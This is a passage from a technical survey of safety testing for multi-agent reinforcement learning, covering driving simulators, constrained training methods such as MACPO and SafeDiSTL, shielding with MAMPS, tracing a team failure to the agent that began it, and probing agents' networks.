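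Simulated road users who react too little cause crashes that people would have avoided. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute four of GIGAFLOW's 15 nuPlan collisions to pedestrians who followed their recorded paths into a car that had stopped or was trying to avoid them. Road users who react too helpfully hide a car's mistakes by braking when it pushes in. In the Tartu training runs, about half of all collisions involved a driver with a collision weight below a tenth of the maximum. The other driver's weight made little difference, so a careful driver had a limited ability to prevent collisions alone. A careful driver will therefore look safer in traffic made up entirely of careful drivers.

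A driver model can also reproduce how people behave around each other and still be wrong about how they behave around an automated car. If people learn that the car always stops, some may step out in front of it or cut in more often. Recordings made before the car was on the road cannot contain this change. As with the human models in Overcooked, testers need recordings of people interacting with the system under test.

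Some researchers try instead to make the driving policy more humanlike. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards self-play agents for behaving as a model of human traffic would, because agents that only maximise reward may act unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, add a small amount of human driving data to self-play. This could prevent conventions like the one in Tartu, where cars on the main road gave way. But if the policy and the simulated drivers used to test it are trained on the same human data, they may share errors that the test will not reveal.

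### Comparing simulators with the road

None of the studies by Cusumano-Towner, Sisask, Feng and their colleagues compares a simulated crash rate with the rate for the same car on public roads. Experiments that compare simulation with reality tend to be small. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) tested two driving systems in four settings: pure simulation, a physical vehicle linked to a simulator, mixed reality, and fully physical tests. Pure simulation and the linked vehicle both simplified important aspects of motion and sensing. Mixed reality made the sensor input more realistic without reducing safety or control. The vehicle was a small-scale model driving indoors around obstacles, so the results are much more informative about cameras and steering than about other drivers.

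Sensing accounts for much of the gap between simulation and real roads, especially for self-play. GIGAFLOW's agents receive the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, and *Pictura* (2026) points out that few if any on-board sensors could supply such information. The Tartu policies assume perfect detection, although walls hide some vehicles and real detectors make mistakes. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains agents on simulated camera views. These inputs are closer to a real car's, but they make the test depend on how well the simulated images match real ones.

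Self-play is nevertheless reaching commercial vehicles. PlusAI (2026), a developer of self-driving trucks, says that its system uses self-play training, but that the planner generates several possible paths and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions and other basic constraints before the truck commits to one. The company's description gives no failure rate. A tester would have to evaluate the learned policy and the safety layer together, because the layer can reject a dangerous path only if it detects the danger, and its checks depend on predicting what other drivers will do.

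Developers could check their simulators against real driving without waiting for crashes. Hard braking, close passes and disputes over who goes first happen often enough to measure in a few weeks of driving. A developer could publish the simulator's predicted rate for each, then drive the same software on the same roads and compare. Matching rates would not show that the simulator is right about crashes, which depend on rarer behaviour. But if people cut in front of the real car twice as often as the simulator predicted, the developer would know that any crash rate from that simulator needs correcting.

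## Robot teams trained under safety constraints

GIGAFLOW's driving agents lose reward when they collide, so enough progress towards a destination can in principle outweigh the penalty for a crash. The right penalty is also hard to find. In *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, Du, Gou and Cai (2025) trained simulated robots to reach their goals without colliding. For the methods that relied on a penalty, they set it at half the reward for reaching a goal. Larger penalties did not make the robots safer and stopped the rewards from converging. Constrained methods instead measure unsafe behaviour separately from reward and set a limit on that behaviour.

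### Reward with a limit on cost

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, formulate the problem as a constrained Markov game. All agents share a reward $R$, and each agent $i$ also has a cost $C_i$ and a limit $c_i$. Training looks for the joint policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t C_i(s_t, a_{i,t})\right] \le c_i \;\text{ for every agent } i.$$

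The designer decides what counts as a cost. In one of the team's tests, a many-legged robot walks down a corridor 12 metres wide. According to the project's code page, *Multi Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, an agent incurs a cost of 1 whenever the robot is within 1.8 metres of a wall or topples over, so a cost may mean only that the robot came too close to a wall.

The limit applies to the expected total cost, which is an average over episodes. Suppose the cost counts the steps during which a robot presses against a person, the limit is 1, and there is no discounting. A team that has no contact in 99 episodes and 100 steps of contact in one episode averages exactly 1, so it satisfies the limit. So does a team with one step of contact in every episode, even though it only brushes against people and the first team crushes somebody. The average doesn't show this difference, so a tester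 should also report the share of episodes with any cost and the cost of the worst episode.

Discounting can hide harm too. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost at step 500 counts for less than 1 percent of the same cost at the start. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) avoids this by dropping the discount and scoring each episode by its worst violation, whenever it happens. Its safety limit still applies to the average over episodes.

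### Moves that are safe alone and unsafe together

Gu and colleagues give the example of two cars crossing a junction unaware of each other. The table shows the cost of each combination.

| | Car B waits | Car B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A waits** | 0 | 0 |
| **Car A goes** | 0 | 1 |

If both cars are waiting, the cost stays the same when only A or only B goes, but rises by 1 when both go. Someone who tested each car only while the other waited would find nothing wrong.

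The same thing can happen with many agents and no collision. In one of Zheng and colleagues' simulations, six districts send traffic through a shared centre, which becomes congested above about 8,786 vehicles. If each district has 1,500 vehicles in the centre, the total of 9,000 exceeds the limit, even though no district has broken a rule of its own. Without any one district's vehicles, the total would be 7,500, well below the limit.

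A joint cost also makes training harder, because it doesn't show which agent should change its behaviour. Zheng and colleagues describe three robots pushing a large payload towards an obstacle. One robot should push sideways while the other two keep pushing towards the goal. If all three receive the same penalty, their corrections conflict and the team can get stuck.

Their method, SafeDiSTL, divides the penalty unequally. It calculates how much a small change in each robot's action would change the episode's worst violation. If $z_i$ is this sensitivity for robot $i$, the robot's share of the penalty is

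$$w_i = \frac{z_i}{\sum_j z_j}.$$

If the payload moves another 3 cm into the obstacle's space and the robots' sensitivities are 4, 1 and 1, the first robot is assigned 2 cm of that movement and the others half a centimetre each. The calculation needs a simulator that can mathematically trace the effect of each action through the rest of the episode. It also ignores the direction of influence, so a robot pushing the payload away from the obstacle may be assigned as large a share as one pushing towards it. These shares guide training and are not meant to identify the agent that began a failure.

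### Limiting cost during training

Gu and colleagues' main method, multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO), trains the agents in rounds. The team first runs its current policies in the simulator, and critics estimate how each action affects future reward and cost. The agents then update their policies one at a time, in random order. Given the updates already made, each agent looks for a small change that raises the team's reward while keeping its own predicted cost within the limit. If the calculation produces a policy that breaks the limit, the agent takes a step that only reduces cost.

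The updates must be small because each agent's cost depends on what the others do. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be agent $i$'s expected cost under the old joint policy and $J_i(\bar\pi)$ its cost under the new one. Gu and colleagues prove that

$$J_i(\bar\pi) \le J_i(\pi) + L_i(\bar\pi_i) + \nu_i \sum_h D(\pi_h, \bar\pi_h), \qquad \nu_i = \frac{4\gamma \max|A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $L_i$ is the predicted change in cost from agent $i$'s own update. $D$ measures how far agent $h$'s action probabilities have moved in the state where they moved most, and $A_i$ is the extra cost of an action compared with the policy's average. The other agents' updates appear only in the last term, so if all agents' policies change little enough, each agent can choose its update based on its own predicted cost.

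The allowed policy change can be very small. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest $A_i$ of 1, $\nu_i$ is 39,600. If agent $i$ is 0.5 below its limit and its own update leaves its predicted cost unchanged, the policy changes of the whole team may add up to only about 0.000013. The theorem guarantees that reward never falls and that every agent's expected cost stays within its limit after every round. It requires a starting team that already meets the limits, exact values of $A_i$ and a check of $D$ in every state. The practical version estimates $A_i$ from samples and limits the average of $D$ instead of its maximum, so the theorem does not cover it.

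Gu and colleagues tested the practical version on simulated robots whose body parts are controlled by different agents. Over five training runs per task, it brought costs to zero or nearly zero, even when it started from unsafe policies. Methods without constraints largely broke the limits, though the best of them earned at least as much reward on every task. This setting is easier than a warehouse with changing robots, because agents that share one body always have the same partners.

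MACPO did worse in later comparisons by the developers of rival methods. Du and colleagues set a limit of one collision per robot per episode. Their published costs appear to be team totals. If so, two versions of MACPO averaged about 2.6 collisions per robot in teams of three and about 4 in teams of six.

Zheng and colleagues tested MACPO on their payload task, along with MAPPO-Lagrangian, a simpler method from Gu and colleagues. MAPPO-Lagrangian subtracts a weighted cost from the reward. The weight rises while the cost is above its limit and falls while it is below. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this method usually needs less computing time than MACPO but does not guarantee hard constraints. The results below are for one obstacle, with six training runs per method and 500 test episodes per run.

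| Method | Reached the goal | No contact with the obstacle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

MACPO's theorem limits the average cost, while this column gives the percentage of episodes without any contact. MACPO's 9.1 percent therefore does not by itself contradict the theorem, even if we ignore the approximations. But a buyer who read "satisfies its safety constraints" would probably expect episodes without contact.

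The last column matters because a team can avoid the obstacle by never getting near it. The payload was not at its goal at the end of about four fifths of MAPPO-Lagrangian's contact-free episodes and more than half of SafeDiSTL's. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL avoided contact and got the payload to its goal in only 3.5 percent of episodes, compared with 2.2 percent for MAPPO-Lagrangian. This difference is smaller than the variation between SafeDiSTL's training runs.

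A safety constraint can also help agents complete their task. In another of Zheng and colleagues' tests, four agents had to stay close enough to communicate while they passed between obstacles. SafeDiSTL's agents reached the destination more often than the unconstrained ones, apparently because staying together reduced collisions with the obstacles.

### Overriding unsafe actions

A different approach, called shielding, leaves the learned policies as they are and checks their actions before the robots carry them out. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) describes a shield for teams of robots. The shield relies on a backup policy, which in the experiments was to brake as hard as possible and then stand still.

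At every step, the shield predicts where the robots would be if they all followed their learned policies for one more step. From there it simulates the backup policy for up to 120 steps, about as long as a robot takes to stop from top speed. If every robot would stop without a collision, the team carries out the learned actions. Otherwise the shield assigns the backup policy to the robots that would fail and checks again.

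The second check is needed because braking can create a new danger. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the middle of three robots is heading for an obstacle and has to brake. The robot on the right would then run into the middle robot, so it brakes too, while the robot on the left can carry on. A simpler shield that treats the team as a single machine would have stopped all three.

The proof assumes that the team starts in a state from which braking is safe. At each step, the shield allows an action only if braking will still be safe afterwards. If it finds no better combination of actions, it makes every robot brake. The team therefore always has a safe way to stop, however bad the learned policies are.

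Zhang and colleagues tested teams of three or four robots among three or four obstacles, with 500 episodes per setting. With four robots and four obstacles, unshielded robots stayed safe in less than half of episodes, even though their training penalized collisions. This figure counts each robot separately, so the share of episodes in which all four stayed safe cannot have been higher. Shielded robots stayed safe in every episode. By the $3/n$ rule, 500 clean episodes alone would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.6 percent, so most of the assurance comes from the proof.

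Shielded teams of three reached their goals almost as often as unshielded teams. In teams of four, success fell substantially. Zhang and colleagues think this was because robots got in each other's way more often and had to brake. The arena also left little room for stopping, since by the published settings a robot at top speed needs 4.5 units of distance to stop and the arena is 2 units wide. Teams using MAMPS still reached far more goals than those using the simpler shield, often about ten times as many. The comparison with unshielded robots is somewhat biased against both shields, because a robot that collided on the way still counted as reaching its goal.

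### The conditions behind each guarantee

| | MACPO's theorem | MAMPS's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| **What it guarantees** | Each agent's expected cost stays within its limit after every training round | No robot enters an unsafe state at any step |
| **Starting point** | A team that already meets its limits | A state from which braking is safe |
| **Model** | Exact cost and reward estimates for every state and action | An exact simulator without randomness |
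| **Communication** | Agents coordinate their updates during training, then act separately | A central controller sees every robot and can override any of them at every step |
| **Co-players** | The agents that trained together | Robots that all obey the shield |

The condition in the last row is the hardest to satisfy outside a closed site. If a person or another company's robot enters the warehouse, MAMPS has no policy from which to predict their movements. A stopped robot counts as safe in the proof because every other robot is under the same control, but a forklift driver could still hit it. MACPO has a similar problem because each agent's expected costs depend on the other agents' policies. Replacing one agent can therefore push the others over their cost limits even if their own policies don't change.

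An inaccurate model also weakens the MAMPS guarantee. If worn brakes are 10 percent weaker than in the simulator, a robot needs about 11 percent more distance to stop. MAMPS keeps a margin around each robot that can absorb small errors, but checking that the margin is large enough requires measuring the real errors. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) found that small errors in what agents observe can also raise a team's safety costs while its task reward holds steady.

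### Larger teams

Ten robots with five possible actions each have nearly 10 million joint actions. Choosing which robots to override in MAMPS presents a similar problem, because a team of 20 allows more than a million combinations. Instead of trying them all, MAMPS only adds robots to the braking group and never removes them, so it needs at most 21 checks. As a result, it may brake more robots than necessary.

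Training methods usually handle large teams by assuming that most agents barely affect each other. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the team's value function into parts that each cover a small interacting group. With groups of three, each part covers only 125 joint actions. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) notes that existing decentralised algorithms assume access to the global state, and describes alternatives that use only information from nearby agents.

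*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) goes further and assumes that agents do not directly influence each other's states or rewards. According to the paper itself, this excludes many standard problems, including the coordination of several robots. For example, the assumption fails for two cars at a junction, because either can crash into the other.

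Du and colleagues tested whether a policy trained in a small team would work in a large one. Their robots exchange messages with neighbours, and each robot's network combines the messages it receives into a fixed-length summary, so the same network works for any number of neighbours. They trained it with three robots and then, without further training, ran it with up to 96. More than 90 percent of episodes ended with every robot at its goal, and each robot had fewer than five collisions per episode on average.

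Fewer than five is good compared with the rival methods, but the limit in training was one. Longer test episodes account for some of the increase. No theorem covers the larger team, because training limited expected costs only for the original team.

Training a large team directly was much less successful. When Du and colleagues trained nine robots together, all nine reached their goals in only 3 percent of test episodes. They later lengthened the episodes for the transfer test because robots in bigger arenas need more time, so the nine robots may have failed partly because they ran out of time.

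The arena also grew with the number of robots. If it grew at the rate used in the team's other experiments, each robot had about as much space with 95 others as with two. The result is therefore good evidence that the policy works over a larger area, but not that it works in a denser crowd. A tester could test the effect of crowding by keeping the arena the same size and adding robots until the collision rate exceeds the limit.

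## Tracing a team failure to the agent that began it

When two robots in a crowded team collide, the cause may be a third robot that drifted off course a few seconds earlier and made one of them swerve. In a cascading failure like this, one agent's error causes errors in others. To repair the team, engineers need to find the agent that began the failure, but the first agent to look unstable may only be the most sensitive to another's earlier error. Team reward may not help either, because all the agents share it and it can stay steady while one agent's policy becomes erratic.

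*Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-stage method. The detection stage flags the first agent whose policy becomes unusually sensitive to what it observes. The traceback stage then checks whether the problem began with another agent.

### Detecting the first unstable agent

Let $a^*$ be the action that agent $i$ currently prefers, given its observation $o$. The method assigns a cost that is low when the policy is confident in that action:

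$$J_i(o) = -\log \pi_i(a^* \mid o).$$

It then changes the observation by a small amount $\eta$, keeps $a^*$ fixed and compares the new cost with a straight-line prediction based on the gradient. The difference is the Taylor error:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = J_i(o+\eta) - \left[J_i(o) + \nabla J_i(o)^\top \eta\right].$$

Suppose the preferred action has a probability of 0.90, which gives a loss of 0.11, and the gradient-based prediction is a rise to 0.15. If the probability falls to 0.86, the prediction is right and the Taylor error is about zero. If the probability falls to 0.60, the loss is 0.51 and the error is 0.36. In this second case, a slight change in what the agent sees could change its action.

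Shefin and colleagues first run the team without faults to learn the normal range of each agent's Taylor error. During a failure, they suspect the first agent whose Taylor error rises well above its own range. The test for each agent uses only that agent's policy and observations, but it can still detect a teammate's fault because the fault changes what the agent observes. For the same reason, it can flag the wrong agent.

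### Tracing the influence back

The traceback stage uses a critic $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, which estimates agent $i$'s future reward from the state and everyone's actions. Shefin and colleagues treat $-Q_i$ as a cost and calculate how it responds to the action of another agent, $j$:

$$g_{ij} = \frac{\partial(-Q_i)}{\partial a_j}, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2(-Q_i)}{\partial a_j^2}, \qquad D_{ij} = g_{ij}^\top H_{ij}\, g_{ij}.$$

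The size of $g_{ij}$ measures how strongly a small change in $j$'s action affects $i$. The sign of $D_{ij}$ shows whether the effect accelerates or levels off as the change grows. If each action is a single number, with $g = 2$ and $H = 3$, a change of 1 raises $i$'s cost by about $2 + 1.5 = 3.5$. Shefin and colleagues call this kind of influence accelerating. With $H = -3$, the same change raises the cost by only 0.5.

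The method then scores each possible source $j$ of agent $i$'s trouble over the steps leading up to the alarm at $t_1$:

$$I_{j \to i} = \sum_t \omega(t_1 - t)\; \mathbf{1}\{D_{ij}^t > 0\}\; \left|\mathcal{L}_j^t - \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_j]\right|.$$

The last factor is how far $j$'s Taylor error was from its normal average. The middle factor drops every step at which $j$'s influence on $i$ was not accelerating, and the weight $\omega$ is larger for recent steps. The method moves to the agent with the highest score and repeats the calculation from there. It stops when the highest score is negligible or belongs to an agent already in the chain.

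### A failure among three agents

In an invented example, a fault starts in agent 2 at step 5, but agent 0 sets off the first alarm at step 7. The table shows how far the other two agents are from their normal averages and whether their influence on agent 0 is accelerating.

| Step | Weight | Agent 1's deviation | Accelerating? | Agent 2's deviation | Accelerating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.1 | Yes |
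| 6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | No | 0.2 | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | 0.3 | No | 0.2 | Yes |

Agent 1 scores 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. Agent 2 scores 0.025 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.325, so the method moves from agent 0 to agent 2, even though agent 1 was more erratic. If neither agent 0 nor agent 1 noticeably influenced agent 2, the search stops there and correctly identifies agent 2 as the source.

The score depends on the sign of $D_{ij}$ but not its size, so an erratic agent with a very slight accelerating influence can outscore a steadier agent with a strong one. This example does not show that weakness.

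Shefin and colleagues also draw the result as an influence graph, which they call a contagion graph. Each arrow runs from one agent to another that failed later, and is labeled with the average strength of the influence and the percentage of steps at which the influence was both strong and accelerating. Each agent is labeled with the number of steps for which it stayed unstable.

One example of the graph uses three agents in Simple Spread, a simulated task in which a team must spread out over landmarks. Agent 2 was forced to take an equally harmful action at two moments. At one moment, its influence on agent 0 was strong and accelerating. Agent 0's Taylor error surged and stayed high for many steps, and the graph's arrow between the two agents had high values. The disturbance at the other moment was smaller and shorter.

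In a five-agent episode, an attack on agent 3 lasted from step 5 to step 8. Agent 1 set off the first alarm at step 7, while agent 3's Taylor error remained fairly low. The traceback correctly identified agent 3 as the source.

### How often the method found the source

Shefin and colleagues trained the teams with two algorithms, MADDPG and HATRPO. The tests used 500 episodes of Simple Spread with three agents, 500 with five agents, and 100 episodes of a StarCraft II battle between three trained agents and three opponents. The researchers created each failure with a worst-action attack, which replaces one agent's action with a harmful one, so they knew which agent had caused it.

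| Task | Algorithm | Detection alone | Wrong first alarms corrected | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft II | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
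| StarCraft II | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

The correction rates cover only cases where an agent further down the chain set off the first alarm. Most of the method's success came from the detection stage, and the traceback performed worst with five agents. Shefin and colleagues think this is because influence in Simple Spread is weak and divided among many teammates, whereas StarCraft II agents depend closely on each other when choosing targets.

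For MADDPG on StarCraft II, detection alone missed 16 percent of sources. Correcting 70.8 percent of those misses would have raised the total to 95.3 percent, but the reported total is 88.2. Either most of the misses were of a kind the 70.8 percent figure doesn't cover, or the traceback replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. The paper's text also gives MADDPG's gains from the second stage as 4.7 to 8.2 percentage points, while its table shows gains of 2.9 to 4.7.

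Random guessing would find the source in a third of cases with three agents and a fifth with five, so the method works on these attacks. But Shefin and colleagues do not compare it with any other way of finding the source, arguing that earlier detectors were built to spot unusual behaviour, not to identify the agent that began it. A much simpler check might do just as well. The attack overrides the action the policy chose, so a tester with access to the policies could look for the agent whose actions were unlikely under its own policy. This check would fail if the fault lay in the policy itself, so such faults would be a better test of the two-stage method.

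### Whether the flagged moments are dangerous

Shefin and colleagues also tested whether the critic's derivatives identify moments when an error does more damage. For each ordered pair of agents, they made the first agent take a harmful action when its influence on the second was strong and accelerating, and again when its influence was weak and not accelerating. The table shows how often the action did more damage in the first case. Chance would give about 50 percent.

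| Algorithm | Task | Larger drop in reward | Larger drop in critic's estimate | Longer instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | Simple Spread, 3 agents | 48.4% | 51.2% | 77.7% |
| MADDPG | Simple Spread, 5 agents | 51.2% | 49.9% | 71.3% |
| MADDPG | StarCraft II | 47.7% | 53.2% | 54.5% |
| HATRPO | Simple Spread, 3 agents | 62.3% | 59.6% | 74.0% |
| HATRPO | Simple Spread, 5 agents | 56.6% | 72.1% | 82.4% |
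| HATRPO | StarCraft II | 52.7% | 45.7% | 59.7% |

The derivatives predicted longer instability well in Simple Spread but only slightly better than chance in StarCraft II. With 600 StarCraft II pairs, chance alone could easily produce anything from 46 to 54 percent, and the range would be wider if pairs from the same episode tend to agree.

Shefin and colleagues conclude that instability reveals weaknesses that reward does not show. But much of this instability may be harmless, which is also consistent with the results. Its duration is calculated from the same Taylor error that the detector uses, so it is not independent evidence of damage. Counting collisions or lost units after each intervention would help show whether the instability does harm.

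### From injected faults to real ones

The method assumes that each failure has a single source. If two agents fail independently, the traceback still follows one chain and identifies only one of them, so the team may fail again after an engineer repairs that agent.

The method also needs each agent's policy and a critic that takes every agent's actions as input. A company could therefore use it on its own fleet but not on a competitor's robots. Engineers would have to keep the critic after training instead of discarding it. Some algorithms never train a suitable critic. HATRPO, for example, learns only the value of a state, so Shefin and colleagues fitted an extra critic to recorded runs. A fitted critic can predict rewards accurately and still have the wrong slope or curvature, especially for harmful actions that rarely appear in the recordings. In these tests, though, correction rates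 with the fitted critics were similar to those with MADDPG's own.

The experimenters knew the source of the failure because they had chosen it, but after an unplanned failure, someone first has to define what counts as the source. Researchers studying teams of language-model agents face this problem because one agent's hallucination can spread through the others' work, as *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the source as the agent that acted at the earliest step where a single correction would have made the team succeed.

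That definition gives no answer when two errors are each enough to cause the failure. If two robots both block a doorway that needs to be completely clear, moving only one leaves it blocked. In such cases, *DCFA* (2026) chooses the error whose correction would reduce the failure most, but the two robots' errors would still tie. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run can have several reasonable explanations because people disagree about what the correct strategy was. It proposes reporting a set of these explanations with reasons.

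Finding the source of a failure in such teams has proved hard. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best existing methods found the step that caused the failure in less than 15 percent of cases on the Who&When benchmark. This figure isn't directly comparable with Shefin and colleagues' results, because picking one step from a long record is harder than picking one agent from three or five.

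### Dividing the team's reward

Another approach divides the team's reward among its members using the Shapley value. Let $v(S)$ be the team's expected reward when only the agents in group $S$ take part. Agent $i$'s share is its average contribution over every order in which the $n$ agents could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right].$$

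Suppose robot A earns 4 alone, robot B earns 2 alone, and together they earn 10. If A joins first, it adds 4. If it joins second, it adds 10 − 2 = 8. Its Shapley value is the average, 6, and B's is the average of 2 and 6, which is 4.

Suppose A develops a fault that matters only when B is nearby. A brakes erratically, B swerves and drops its load, and the pair's reward falls from 10 to 4. The Shapley values fall to 3 for A and 1 for B, a loss of 3 each. Each robot would lose the same amount if B had started the failure. Shapley values divide the loss fairly in a precise sense, but they cannot identify which agent started a failure that occurs only when the agents are together.

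Shapley values, which estimate how much each agent contributes to the team's reward, are better at finding agents that contribute little than at tracing a failure to the agent that began it. In *Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021), one of six agents in an apple-harvesting game had a Shapley value close to zero. When the researchers removed it, the team's reward stayed at about 450. The researchers warn that the values are averages over many episodes and cannot explain a single episode or action.

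The result also depends on what replaces a missing agent. Heuillet and colleagues tried replacements that did nothing, acted at random or copied another agent's action. In the harvesting game, the idle and copying replacements gave values that differed by 73.1 reward units on average, partly because a copying agent, unlike an idle one, can strip the trees. They recommend the idle replacement where the game allows it.

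Calculating Shapley values exactly becomes impractical for large teams, since 20 agents can form more than a million groups. Even estimating them from 1,000 samples per agent took Heuillet and colleagues about ten hours for five agents. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023) use a faster measure in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*. At each step, they copy the simulator, make one agent do nothing and record how much the team's reward changes. The results correlate strongly with Shapley values, and the computation required grows only in proportion to the number of agents. But each comparison covers a single step, so it misses errors that reduce the reward only at later steps.

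*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) measures, without using reward, how one agent's action changes its co-players' certainty about what to do. But greater certainty does not necessarily mean that the action helped them. In a game of tag, the prey became more certain as predators approached, while their expected reward fell.

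### Explaining one episode

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) adapts Shapley values to a single episode. In its example, an AI system recommends treatments for a simulated sepsis patient, and a simulated clinician can override it. The treatment fails, but by the paper's estimate, overriding the AI at step 10 would have given an 82 percent chance of success.

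Triantafyllou and colleagues then split this effect by how it would have reached the outcome. The patient's changed condition accounts for 54.4 percent, and the later decisions of the clinician and the AI account for the other 45.6 percent. They use Shapley values to divide the second part between the clinician and the AI. If the clinician could not have foreseen how the AI would respond, the researchers suggest assigning the clinician 73.5 percent of the blame for the action instead of all of it.

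This is much closer than an average over episodes to what an accident investigator needs. But the investigator must choose which action to examine, and the answer depends on assumptions about how chance events would have turned out if the agent had acted differently. Several models can fit the same records yet imply different outcomes for those events.

### Tests with people

Shefin, Heuillet, Selmonaj and their colleagues report no tests with human operators. The closest study is *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It presents a method that rates an agent as important if randomising its actions would change the team's reward. The researchers showed 36 people replays with the important agents marked, and 58 percent thought the method helped to identify flaws in the team's strategy. The participants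 gave opinions but did not have to diagnose a fault.

An important agent may be working perfectly, like a football player who has the ball and is about to score. Researchers could test source tracing directly by giving operators recordings of failures with known causes, showing the influence graph to only half of the operators, and comparing how often each group repairs the right agent.

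## Looking inside agents and explaining them to people

Once researchers know which agent began a failure, they look inside its network to explain why it acted as it did. One of the most detailed attempts studied agents playing Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, on a map that changes every game. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents together, each for about 450,000 games. The agents received only the pixels on the screen and the game points, and they won more often than strong human players.

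### Reading game facts from a network

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five moments between the recent past and the near future. This gave them 200 facts whose true values they could take from the game engine. For each fact they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the network's internal activity $h$:

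$$P(\text{yes} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training a probe adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, while the agent does not change. The team used 4.5 million game situations and scored the probes on games it had not used to fit them.

The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" situation above a random "no" situation, so random guessing scores 50 percent. Probes for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91 percent on the best agent and 70 percent on one trained by self-play. Probes could detect facts about the agent's own base early in training and facts about its teammate later. The researchers also probed an untrained network for comparison, because even random weights pass on some of the information in the pixels, so a probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing.

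Some facts could be read from a single neuron, such as one that was active only when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. This information was spread over many neurons after 45,000 games and concentrated in one by about 200,000 games. Jaderberg and colleagues called a neuron distinctly selective if a simple threshold on its activity gave the right answer in more than 97 percent of 450,000 time steps. That standard is weak for rare events, because if a teammate holds the flag 3 percent of the time, always answering "no" is right 97 percent of the time. Using such a neuron as an alarm requires separate figures for missed events and false alarms.

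A network can also contain information that has no effect on what the agent does. Suppose a warehouse robot observes the free distance ahead, $d$, and whether a person is nearby, $p$, which is 1 or 0. Its network has two internal values and computes the robot's speed from them:

$$h_1 = d + p, \qquad h_2 = d - p, \qquad \text{speed} = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2) = d.$$

A probe can perfectly recover $p$, which represents whether a person is present, as $(h_1 - h_2)/2$. But $p$ cancels out of the speed, so the robot drives equally fast either way. An engineer who saw only the probe's perfect score might conclude that the robot takes people into account. To check, the engineer would have to change $p$ inside the network and see whether the robot slows down.

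Jaderberg and colleagues count a fact as known to the agent if a probe decodes it accurately. By that definition, the robot "knows" about the person. Their probe scores are good evidence of what the networks contain, but not of which facts the agents act on.

The researchers did use an intervention to test whether the agents won merely because they aimed better than people. The agents hit opponents with 80 percent of their attempts, compared with 48 percent for people. When the researchers cancelled some of the agents' hits, lowering their accuracy to about 40 percent, their win rate against scripted opponents fell only from about 100 to 90 percent, so aim was only part of their advantage.

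### Policies that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck makes interventions easier by building the named facts into the policy. Grupen and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, applied the idea to teams of agents, and Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, gives a fuller account. The policy has two stages. One turns the observation $o$ into estimates $\hat c$ of named concepts, such as a teammate's position or whether it is carrying soup. The other chooses an action $a$ from those estimates alone:

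$$\hat c = f(o), \qquad a \sim \pi^{\text{act}}(\,\cdot \mid \hat c).$$

During training, the simulator supplies the true value $c_j$ of each concept, and the policy pays for wrong estimates as well as for low reward:

$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda \sum_j L_j(c_j, \hat c_j).$$

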